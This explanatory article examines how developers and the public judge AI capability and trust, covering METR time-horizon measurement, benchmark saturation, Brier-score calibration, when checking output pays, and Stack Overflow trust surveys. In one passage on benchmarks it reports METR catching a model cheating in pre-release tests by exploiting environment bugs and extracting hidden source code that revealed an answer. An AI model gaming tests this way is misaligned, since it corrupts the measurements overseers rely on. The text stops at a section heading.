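# How professionals and the public judge what AI can do: peer opinion, expert opinion and trust

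## What is being judged, by whom, and on what evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer questions and carry out research tasks, and people who deal with them have to judge what they can do. For example, a programmer decides whether to give a bug to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code over many steps with little supervision. A voter decides whether to take seriously the talk of machines replacing office workers. Psychologists, computer scientists and pollsters study how people form these views, how much they adopt them from one another, and how well the views match how the systems perform in tests.

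Professionals and the public are judging capability, meaning what an AI system can do under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a model that solves a programming problem when it can run its code and try again may fail when it gets a single attempt. Capability is also separate from how much a system helps a particular person. An agent might write a correct database query in a minute and still save no time for someone who needs ten minutes to check it. Trust is different from both, and is the expectation that a tool's output will be good enough for the purpose. It is well calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. It can also have more or less resolution, which is the ability to tell the tool's good answers from its bad ones.

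### The public, the users and the "experts"

Research on how people judge AI's abilities deals with three groups. The first is the general public, which includes everyone, whether or not they have used AI. The second is professionals who use AI tools at work. Studies of this group focus heavily on software engineers, probably because it is fairly easy to check whether code runs. The third is people who build or study AI, including staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, academics, and evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. The groups overlap, and an OpenAI researcher who uses AI at work belongs to all three.

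"Expert" is ambiguous here because it covers people who know different things. An engineer who has used coding agents daily for a year knows in detail which of her own tasks they get right, but she may have no idea what next year's models will do. A forecaster may know the long-run trends very well but never have used an agent on a large codebase. Someone who builds models sees unreleased systems and internal data that the other two can't.

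Insiders can see evidence about AI that others can't. In November 2026, METR assessed how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even with access to that evidence, researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain, and much of it had several plausible readings. What a poll of "AI experts" shows therefore depends partly on which kind of expert answered and what they were in a position to know.

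### Own use, other people's reports, and measurement

People form beliefs about what AI can do from their own use, other people's reports, and measurements. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and it does so in four minutes. A colleague then tells her that the same agent spent an afternoon breaking the billing system. Later she sees a chart suggesting that agents can handle jobs that take a programmer days.

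All of this can be true at once. Her own trial covered one task, which she picked. Somebody thought the colleague's story was worth telling, and people rarely retell dull successes. The chart covers a set of test tasks that may be nothing like her work. She also saw it only in somebody's screenshot, and most people learn about measurements secondhand, much as they hear a colleague's story. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting METR's best-known chart on X, often with the message that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

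Other people's reports can influence someone in two ways. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gives the standard definitions. Informational influence is influence to accept what another person says "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to conform to another's positive expectations, which in practice means doing or saying what will win approval. An engineer who tries an agent because a careful colleague found it reliable is responding to informational influence. An engineer who praises the agent in a meeting because the head of department is keen on it is responding to normative influence, and may privately think it is useless. Informational influence normally changes a person's private opinion, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*.

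Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two usually occur together, which makes them hard to separate outside a laboratory. In their experiment, students did the easy task of matching a line to one of three others, after seeing the choices of three supposed fellow participants. Those choices were plainly wrong on 24 of 36 trials. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button went along with the error 5.92 times on average. The average rose to 12.47 among students who answered in the same way but were told that they were a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. The wrong answers were no better as evidence in the team condition, so Deutsch and Gerard attributed the difference to normative influence. Students in teams went along more often even though the prize was for accuracy and each error hurt their team. The samples were small (15 people in teams,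 13 not), and judging lines is very different from judging software. But if a sense of belonging can have this effect when the right answer is obvious, there is reason to expect something similar when people judge a new AI model, where the right answer is not obvious.

### What each kind of measurement can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers can run on one model after another. Few methods are better for comparing systems, but a benchmark becomes less useful as models approach the maximum score. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to computer science. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and scores have little room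 left to rise. Differences between models in that range could be noise.

A score can also depend on decisions that few readers hear about. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts.

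Most benchmark tasks are also self-contained and have answers that a program can check, while a lot of work involves other people, shifting goals and disagreement about whether the result is any good. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

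A randomised trial, by contrast, tests whether the tool helps. Experimenters randomly assign people to work with or without AI, or randomly choose which tasks allow it, so a difference in speed or quality can't come from keener people having adopted the tool first. METR has run trials of this kind with software developers. But a trial covers only the people who agreed to take part, working on particular tasks with the tools available then. Better tools may have replaced those by the time the results come out.

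Records of real work come closest to what most people want to know, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the company's own researchers and the agents they use. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But the researchers chose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed over those months. Better models could explain the rise, but so could a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the tasks in the record differ from the ones left out. In this case, the researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over. Success also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's data succeeded at 79% of checks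 on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model.

A survey records what people believe or say they would do, so it is well suited to studying trust but not to measuring capability. OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question about their agents. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, the most capable ones available. This is good evidence that these people value their agents highly, but nobody had to make the trade, and researchers interviewed for the same report complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

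### The time horizon

The chart in the engineer's feed plots time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes half the time. This measure is useful because it puts weak and strong models on the same scale, whereas there is no obvious way to compare 90% on one exam with 40% on a harder one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

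1. METR assembles tasks of very different lengths, from seconds to many hours, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, where possible by paying programmers to do it.
2. An AI agent attempts the tasks, and METR records its successes and failures.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

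The fitted chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. The same curve gives horizons for stricter standards. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours reaches 80% success only on tasks of three hours or less if *b* is 1, and only on tasks of 45 minutes or less if *b* is 0.5. One can therefore infer little about reliability from the 50% horizon without also knowing *b*.

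The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that the agent is usually much faster. The agent would fail about half of the test tasks of that length, and METR's original tasks are all software tasks, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can do any 12-hour job.

The human times are a weak point. METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, since an error that multiplies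 all the human times by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if stronger programmers did the harder tasks, which remains untested.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that they are, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

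### METR's update of 20 November 2026

By early 2026 the test suite was running out of hard tasks. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

The November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks that have checkable answers. In January, METR (2026) had given a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. The horizon grows tenfold in a year at the new rate, compared with three- to fourfold at the older one.

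The new suite has longer tasks, but its human times are mostly estimates, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Following the news site The Information, Faisal describes the models' reach as "about a work week", which sounds closer to 40 hours than 27. That may be loose rounding or a different reading of the results, but readers of the headline will remember a week.

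Results were weaker where the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its own staff scored them and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It is much harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time yet.

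People disagree about how far the 27-hour figure applies to ordinary work. OpenAI's agents finished a little under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on that work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looks at the stricter 80% standard. The horizon at that standard is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, in Faisal's summary, and estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that the charts badly mislead people about current AI. This seems right as a warning against reading the chart as a forecast of office work, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. Some of the tasks that staff delegated may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Performance rose quickly during 2026 on either measure.

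If the 3.6-month doubling holds, someone who last tried these tools in May is judging AI by systems with about a third of the time horizon of November's. People who track these numbers professionally also have trouble keeping up. On 14 January, when the leading model's time horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that guess much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is closer to the January guess, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so it can't show which guess was better.

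## When trust in an AI tool is well calibrated, and what surveys of trust measure

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra could check her own guesses because she had written down a number and a date. Few people who use AI at work do this. They have a sense that a tool is good, or good at some things, and this shows in how closely they read its output. Pollsters ask about that sense and report the answers as "trust". Those answers don't establish whether people trust a tool too much or too little. Judging that requires some definitions and a little arithmetic to work out the right level of trust.

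### Trust, reliance, adoption and liking

Adoption, reliance, trust and liking usually rise and fall together, but they don't have to. A developer who starts using a coding agent every day has adopted it. When she merges code that the agent wrote, she is relying on it. She may expect its database queries to be right nine times out of ten, and that expectation is trust. She may still not like the agent much, because it took over the part of the job she enjoyed.

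Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviews research on how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and other automated systems. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. The agent can be a machine or another person. They argue that beliefs about a machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent use. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect use.

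Inferring trust from behaviour is risky. A developer who merges code unread at the end of the day probably doesn't trust it more than she did that morning. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a warning from Baltes and colleagues against treating either acceptance of AI output or reliance on it as a sufficient measure of trust. One reason is that people rely on an AI more when its output takes more effort to check, a finding that *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites from earlier experiments. Their reliance can increase without any change in their opinion of the AI.

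Good questionnaires measure trust separately from related attitudes and behaviour. At Google, Paradis, Murillo and colleagues measured satisfaction, helpfulness and trust in accuracy separately (*Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools*, 2025). They also tested their questions about attitudes to AI on eight engineers, who read each question aloud, put it in their own words and explained how they would answer. They found that some questions already published by other teams were vague or asked two things at once. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, asks how much people trusted the quality of AI output over the past three months and, separately, how much they relied on AI (*Survey Questions*, 2025), so a respondent can report relying on AI a great deal but trusting it only a little.

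### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See wanted to explain why people sometimes rely on a machine when they shouldn't and sometimes refuse help they could use. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Maximal trust would have made the first problem worse and maximal suspicion the second, so trust should match what the machine can do. Lee and See describe this match in three ways.

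Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches a machine's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability, and it is poor if large differences in capability barely change a person's trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A developer whose trust has high functional specificity trusts an agent to write unit tests but not to migrate a database. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, she revises it when the vendor replaces the model.

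Being wary of automation doesn't necessarily make someone better at judging it. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, under one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine is doing, and say that the idea needs more work. This is a single odd laboratory result, but it is a reason not to assume that sceptics in an office are more careful than their colleagues.

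### The Brier score

Calibration and resolution can both be measured if people state their trust as a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. If *p* is the probability a developer gave that an AI tool's suggestion was right, and *o* is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, the score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² across all suggestions. Zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

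Two developers use a tool that is right on 80 of 100 suggestions. Developer A gives every suggestion an 80% chance of being right. Each correct suggestion adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so A's average score is 0.160. Developer B sorts the same suggestions into two groups. She gives 60 of them a 95% chance, and 57 are right. She gives the other 40 a 57.5% chance, and 23 are right. Her average score, calculated the same way, is 0.126.

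Both developers are perfectly calibrated, since things happen exactly as often as they expect. To see where B's advantage comes from, group the suggestions by stated probability and split the score up:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability in each group and the share that was right.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right in each group and the share right overall.
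- Uncertainty is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share right overall.

The first two averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both developers because they use the same tool, and both have a calibration error of zero. A's resolution is zero because she has only one group. B's resolution is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.4 × (0.575 − 0.80)², or about 0.034, which accounts for the whole difference between them.

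"Resolution" means something slightly different here than in Lee and See. A developer might expect 81% on B's good group and 79% on the bad one. Lee and See would call that poor resolution, because a big difference in the tool produces a tiny difference in trust. Under the Brier score, she gets full credit for resolution because she has sorted the suggestions correctly, and loses points for calibration instead. Her total score is still worse than B's.

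### When it pays to check

A better score helps a developer only if it changes what she does. Suppose that checking a suggestion takes 5 minutes and catches every error, and that an uncaught error takes up 60 more minutes than one she catches. If the suggestion has probability *p* of being correct, accepting it unchecked adds an average of 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes. This saves time only if that average is below 5 minutes, which requires *p* to be above about 92%. In general, if checking takes *c* minutes and an uncaught error adds *L* minutes, accepting unchecked saves time when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*.

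A never puts the chance that a suggestion is correct above 80%, so she checks everything, which takes 500 minutes. B accepts the 60 suggestions in her good group unread, loses 180 minutes to the three errors among them, and spends 200 minutes checking the other 40, for a total of 380 minutes. Two more developers, C and D, are poorly calibrated. C gives every suggestion a 95% chance of being correct. D sorts the suggestions into the same two groups as B but is too pessimistic, expecting 85% of the good group and 40% of the bad group to be correct.

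| Developer | Expects | Brier score | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 0.160 | 500 |
| B | 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 | 0.126 | 380 |
| C | 95% on all 100 | 0.183 | 1,200 |
| D | 85% on 60, 40% on 40 | 0.145 | 500 |

C accepts everything and bears the consequences of 20 errors. D has a better Brier score than A but saves no time, because none of D's expectations reaches the 92% needed to skip checking. Telling good output from bad saves time only if the person is also willing to act on that judgment. A could lower her expectation from 80% to 30% without losing any time, since she checks everything anyway. Miscalibration does harm only when it changes whether a person checks the output.

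The threshold depends on how long a check takes and how much time is lost to an uncaught error. If a check took 20 minutes, the threshold would drop to 67%, and A would go from checking everything to relying on the tool without any checks, even though her trust would still be 80%. If an uncaught error wasted 5,000 minutes, as a security hole might, she would need to be 99.9% sure before skipping a five-minute check.

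Real checks also miss errors. If a check catches only a fraction *d* of them, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*dL*), which is 83% for a check that catches half. A weaker check is therefore more reasonable to skip, and many common checks are weak. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people and found that 73.3% ran the code and looked at the output, while 26.7% used unit tests and 20.7% had a colleague review it. Running code shows whether it crashes, but is much less likely to reveal a wrong result in a case nobody tried. Tests help less if the AI wrote them along with the code, since, as *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out, they are then no longer independent evidence.

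B has seen 57 successes in 60. Even if she kept perfect records, her true success rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 98%, so she can't tell whether it is above the 92% threshold. Most developers keep no records. It seems unlikely that many people know their tool's error rate on a given kind of task well enough to apply the rule precisely, though they may get the easy cases right.

### Stale trust

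Even a developer who collected enough cases would still be judging a tool that keeps changing. Time horizons grow about tenfold in a year at METR's November 2026 rate, so a view formed a year ago is based on a tool with about a tenth of the current horizon.

The error in trust caused by a tenfold error in time horizon depends on the task and need not be tenfold. Suppose a developer formed her view when the best agent had a horizon of two hours, and METR's success curve applies with slope parameter *b* = 1. She would have seen the agent succeed on 33% of four-hour tasks and 89% of fifteen-minute tasks. With a horizon of 20 hours, those rates rise to 83% and 99%. If her trust still matches the old rates, it is now 50 percentage points too low on the long tasks and 10 points too low on the short ones.

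In this example, the smaller error could change her checking habits more. Under the five-minute rule, she was right to check the short tasks at 89%, but at 99% checking them wastes her time. She should still check the long tasks at 83%, but she should now hand over work she used to do herself. These numbers are illustrative, since the curve describes METR's test tasks and agents do worse on a lot of ordinary work. But old opinions should still be most wrong about tasks near the limit of what the tool could do when the person last looked.

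Trust based on out-of-date experience can also be too high. People hand over harder work as tools improve, and a developer who learned to expect a 95% success rate on fifteen-minute jobs may expect the same on jobs that take a day. People do tend to notice when they have trusted a tool too much. A participant in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed developers over time, recalled that the AI had got some code templates completely wrong and said, "I was overconfident in the output".

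Too little trust is harder to correct than too much, because people who stop giving a job to the tool no longer see how well it does that job. In LeadDev's *Trust in AI coding tools is plummeting* (2025), Andrey Korchak, a longtime chief technology officer, said that one of the most common stories of 2025 was of a person who tries a coding agent expecting magic and watches it mess up the architecture. Many such people then stop using the tool, he said. If they haven't tried one since, their opinion in late 2026 is accurate about the tool they used, but nobody would choose that tool today.

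### The Stack Overflow surveys, 2023 to 2025

The most widely quoted figures on programmers' trust in AI tools come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that has surveyed programmers every year since 2011 and added questions about AI in 2023. For the earlier trust question, respondents rated how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output, from high trust to high distrust.

| Year | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
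|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | 42% | 27% |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% |

In 2023, 42% of respondents trusted AI, 3% highly and 39% somewhat (Stack Overflow, *Hype or not?*, 2023). Wright (2023), in *Developers*, reports the distrust figure for that year. Trust was 43% in 2024 (VentureBeat, *Stack Overflow survey reveals growing gen AI usage among developers*, 2024). In 2025, 33% trusted AI, including only 3% who trusted it highly, and 46% distrusted it (ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) gives the shares using AI in all three years.

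The usual summary is that developers use AI more and trust it less. The "84%" in many headlines about 2025 includes people who only planned to use AI, but *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* describes all 84% as "now using AI coding tools". The trust figure is not quite settled either. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) puts it at 29% for the same survey, perhaps because it counts a different group of respondents.

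The fall in trust in 2025 does not seem to come from a change in the survey's answer options. Stack Overflow's retrospective says that a new neutral answer redistributed the responses that year, so some people who would once have said they "somewhat" trusted AI may have chosen it instead. But a neutral answer seems to have been available earlier, since Wright reports that 31% were undecided in 2023, and the 2024 figures for trust and distrust add up to 74%, which leaves a quarter of respondents in between. A new neutral answer also couldn't explain why distrust rose by 15 points, because it would draw people away from both sides.

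A change in who answered the question is a more serious possibility. The 2023 figures cover only people who used AI or planned to, while the announcements of the 2025 results refer to "developers" in general. Suppose the 2025 figures include the 16% who neither used AI nor planned to, and all of them distrusted it. Then among the rest, 39% trusted AI (33 out of 84) and 36% distrusted it (30 out of 84). Even in this extreme case, trust falls by four points instead of ten. A change in respondents could therefore explain some of the decline, but it is hard to explain all of it this way.

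### The change of question in 2026

In 2026 Stack Overflow changed the question to ask how far people trusted what AI tools or agents produced in their workflow. The new wording dropped "accuracy" and added agents. More importantly, the answer options now describe the circumstances in which people trust AI rather than how strongly they trust it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports results for 14,304 people.

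| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's headline was that more than 87% had "some level of trust" in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% combines every answer that begins with "I trust it", and three of those four answers come with a restriction. A developer who uses an agent every day, reads everything it writes and never accepts any of it without checking would probably have said in 2025 that she somewhat distrusted its accuracy. In 2026 the closest answer is that she trusts it when she can easily verify the output. The survey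 would count her as distrusting AI in 2025 and trusting it in 2026, even though her opinion hadn't changed.

Whether trust rose or fell between these two surveys depends on which answers are added together. If trust means trusting AI for "many tasks", whether or not those include important decisions, it fell from about a third to 22.9% in 2026. If distrust means not trusting AI for most tasks or trusting it only for low-risk ones, distrust also fell, from 46% to 28.5%. Another grouping shows trust nearly tripling, but none of these comparisons is like for like.

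The group who answered may also have changed. Only 74 people chose the answer for those who were unsure or didn't use AI, which suggests that hardly any non-users were asked the question. If the 2025 figures do include non-users, the two years differ in who answered as well as in what they read.

Stack Overflow's figures on favourable views of AI tools make a real tripling of trust even less plausible. Between 2024 and 2025, favourable views fell by 12 points and trust fell by 10. Between 2025 and 2026, favourable views rose only from 60% to 62%, so it would be strange if the share of developers who trust the tools had nearly tripled. Trust may well have risen somewhat, since the tools improved so much, but these surveys can't show by how much.

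Whether the most popular answer describes trust is also debatable. Lee and See say that trust matters when people can't fully understand or supervise a machine and are vulnerable if it fails. Someone who verifies the output has removed most of that vulnerability and is trusting her own check. On this reading, only the 39% who chose one of the other three "trust" answers were expressing trust in the AI. A more generous reading is that AI is more often right on work that is easy to verify, so people are reporting where the tool is good. Models tend to be stronger where a program can check the answer. The wording allows both readings, and some respondents probably had each in mind.

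### Who answers

Stack Overflow (2025) did not select its 49,009 respondents at random. It recruited them mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, and notes that heavy users of the site were more likely to see the invitation. A random sample of 14,304 people would have a margin of error under one percentage point. The large number of respondents is little reassurance here, because people who answered may differ from those who didn't, and a larger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem.

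The most likely source of distortion is AI use itself, because programmers who now put all their questions to a chatbot have less reason to visit Stack Overflow and so are less likely to come across its survey. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they were visiting the site less for simple questions. Total responses fell from 65,437 in 2024 to 30,903 in 2026. If the people who left are the ones who trust AI most, the survey understates trust, and does so more each year. We can only guess at their attitudes, but the fall in responses is large enough to make this a concern.

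The mix of countries in a survey also affects its overall trust figure. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). If Indian respondents replaced German ones in a tenth of the sample, overall trust would rise by 3.4 points without anyone changing their mind. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, weights the answers to its developer survey to correct for such imbalances, but its *Developer Ecosystem 2025 Methodology* (2025) warns that unexpected fluctuations can remain.

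Stack Overflow stopped asking respondents in 2026 whether they were developers by profession, so for 2026 Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) instead counts people who create code as a primary part of their job. The question about use also changed, from AI tools "in your development process" to AI tools or agents "in your role at work". A programmer who uses a chatbot only to write emails could answer yes to the new question and no to the old one.

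Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells human-checked technical knowledge to companies building AI. In 2025 its chief executive called the growing lack of trust the survey's key finding and offered "a trusted human intelligence layer" as part of the answer. In 2026 the company advertised a rise in trust instead. The survey's counts are useful however the company presents them, as long as readers check the wording of the question first.

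### Does trust rise with use?

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (November 2026), a smaller survey, looks at trust and use in the same people. Of the developers surveyed, 36% agreed that they often trust their tools more than themselves, and 47% disagreed. When it came to worrying about relying on AI tools too much, 58% agreed that they did and 30% disagreed. So quite a few people trust the tools a great deal while worrying that they rely on them too much, which a single question about trust would not show.

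The survey combines four of the statements into a trust index and compares it with an index of how much each person uses AI. Trust rises with use, but the trend is not particularly strong. It looks much stronger once the analysis averages out individual differences. Agreement with five of the seven attitude statements changes strongly as use increases. For example, heavy users are less inclined to call AI overhyped and more inclined to trust the agent over themselves. Worry about relying too much on AI doesn't change with use.

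The survey's link between use and trust calls for caution. According to the survey's analysis, scores on two of the five statements go up with use "almost by definition". Both are part of the trust index, so the index would rise somewhat with use whatever people thought of the tools' accuracy. The survey also compares different people at one moment. It describes respondents as becoming more trusting "with more experience", but the data would look the same if people who trusted AI from the start used it more.

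Other surveys also find that people who use AI more often tend to view it more favourably. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a short poll in which 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. In the 2026 annual survey, 71% of daily users viewed AI at least somewhat positively, compared with 62% of all respondents. The association is probably real, but it could arise because experience improves people's opinions, because sceptics stop using AI, or both. Only a study that follows the same people as their use changes could separate these explanations.

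### Is high use with low trust inconsistent?

High use combined with low trust seems mostly sensible under the checking rule, at least where checks are quick, although commentators often present it as a paradox. In the earlier example, checking the tool's code takes five minutes. Suppose that writing the code by hand takes 30 minutes, and that the developer does so whenever a check finds the tool's version wrong. Using the tool and checking then takes 5 + 30 × (1 − *p*) minutes on average, where *p* is the probability that the tool's version is right. This is faster than doing the work by hand whenever *p* is above about 17%. Accepting the output unchecked is still worthwhile only when *p* is above 92%.

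When the chance that a suggestion is right lies between 17% and 92%, it makes sense to use the tool but check its suggestions. On the suggestions that B expects to be right 57.5% of the time, she spends about 18 minutes on average instead of 30. If asked whether she trusts the tool's accuracy on that kind of work, she could reasonably say no, even though she would be foolish to stop using it.

This depends heavily on how long checking takes. If a check takes 20 minutes, using the tool and checking its output beats working by hand only above 67%, and above 67% accepting the output unchecked is better still. Checking is then never the best choice, so the developer should write the code herself below 67% and accept the output unchecked above it. Heavy use with low trust therefore makes sense for output that someone can check quickly, but is hard to defend for output that takes nearly as long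 to check as to produce. The most common complaint in the 2025 survey, which ADTmag reports came from 66% of respondents, was about AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". This matters because an answer that is almost right usually takes longer to check than one that is obviously wrong.

Developers' reported use fits the rule fairly well. In the 2026 survey, those who develop with AI mostly use it to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Familiar code is quick to check, and an error in it is less likely to take a service down than an error in running a live system. This looks like functional specificity in Lee and See's sense, and it is the best evidence in these surveys that developers distinguish between tasks. Erin Yepis, an analyst at Stack Overflow, interpreted the 2025 fall in trust similarly,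 telling LeadDev that developers were learning where AI does and doesn't fit into their workflows.

Survey answers about checking AI-generated code are weak evidence of whether developers' trust is well calibrated. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* found that 25.0% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and that 99.1% had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. A developer who accepts only suggestions with a 95% chance of being right, and skips a five-minute check because it isn't worth the time, has about a 95% chance of letting in at least one error after 60 of them. Nearly everyone who uses these tools sensibly will therefore have accepted a bug. Accepting bugs would count against them if it happened more often than the saved time justified, but a question about whether it has ever happened can't measure that.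 The 25.0% is also ambiguous, because someone who can tell which suggestions are likely to be wrong shouldn't read every line.

Some people may also combine low trust with high use because their employer expects them to use AI. DORA asks respondents how mandatory they feel AI use is at work, and for those who feel strongly that it is, daily use is little evidence of either trust or judgement. Stack Overflow's figures don't distinguish this group from developers who have learned that checking takes little effort.

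Surveys of trust cannot show whether anyone's trust is well calibrated. A developer whose agent is right 95% of the time and one whose agent is right 40% of the time could both truthfully say that they trust it when they can easily verify the output. To tell whether either developer's trust is well calibrated, researchers would have to record what the developer expected of particular pieces of work and then check how the work turned out.

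## Whether professionals can tell how much AI helps them

An engineer who says that AI has tripled her productivity may be wrong about how long her work would have taken without it. She may be right about the time but overestimate the value of the extra work. Or she may be right about both while her company ships no more software than before, because the extra code is waiting for a colleague to review it. Researchers need different evidence to detect each of these problems.

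Mistakes about how much time AI saves are the easiest to detect. Researchers can ask people to predict the time saved, randomly assign whether they may use AI, and then time the work. METR did this with software developers in early 2025.

### METR's 2025 trial

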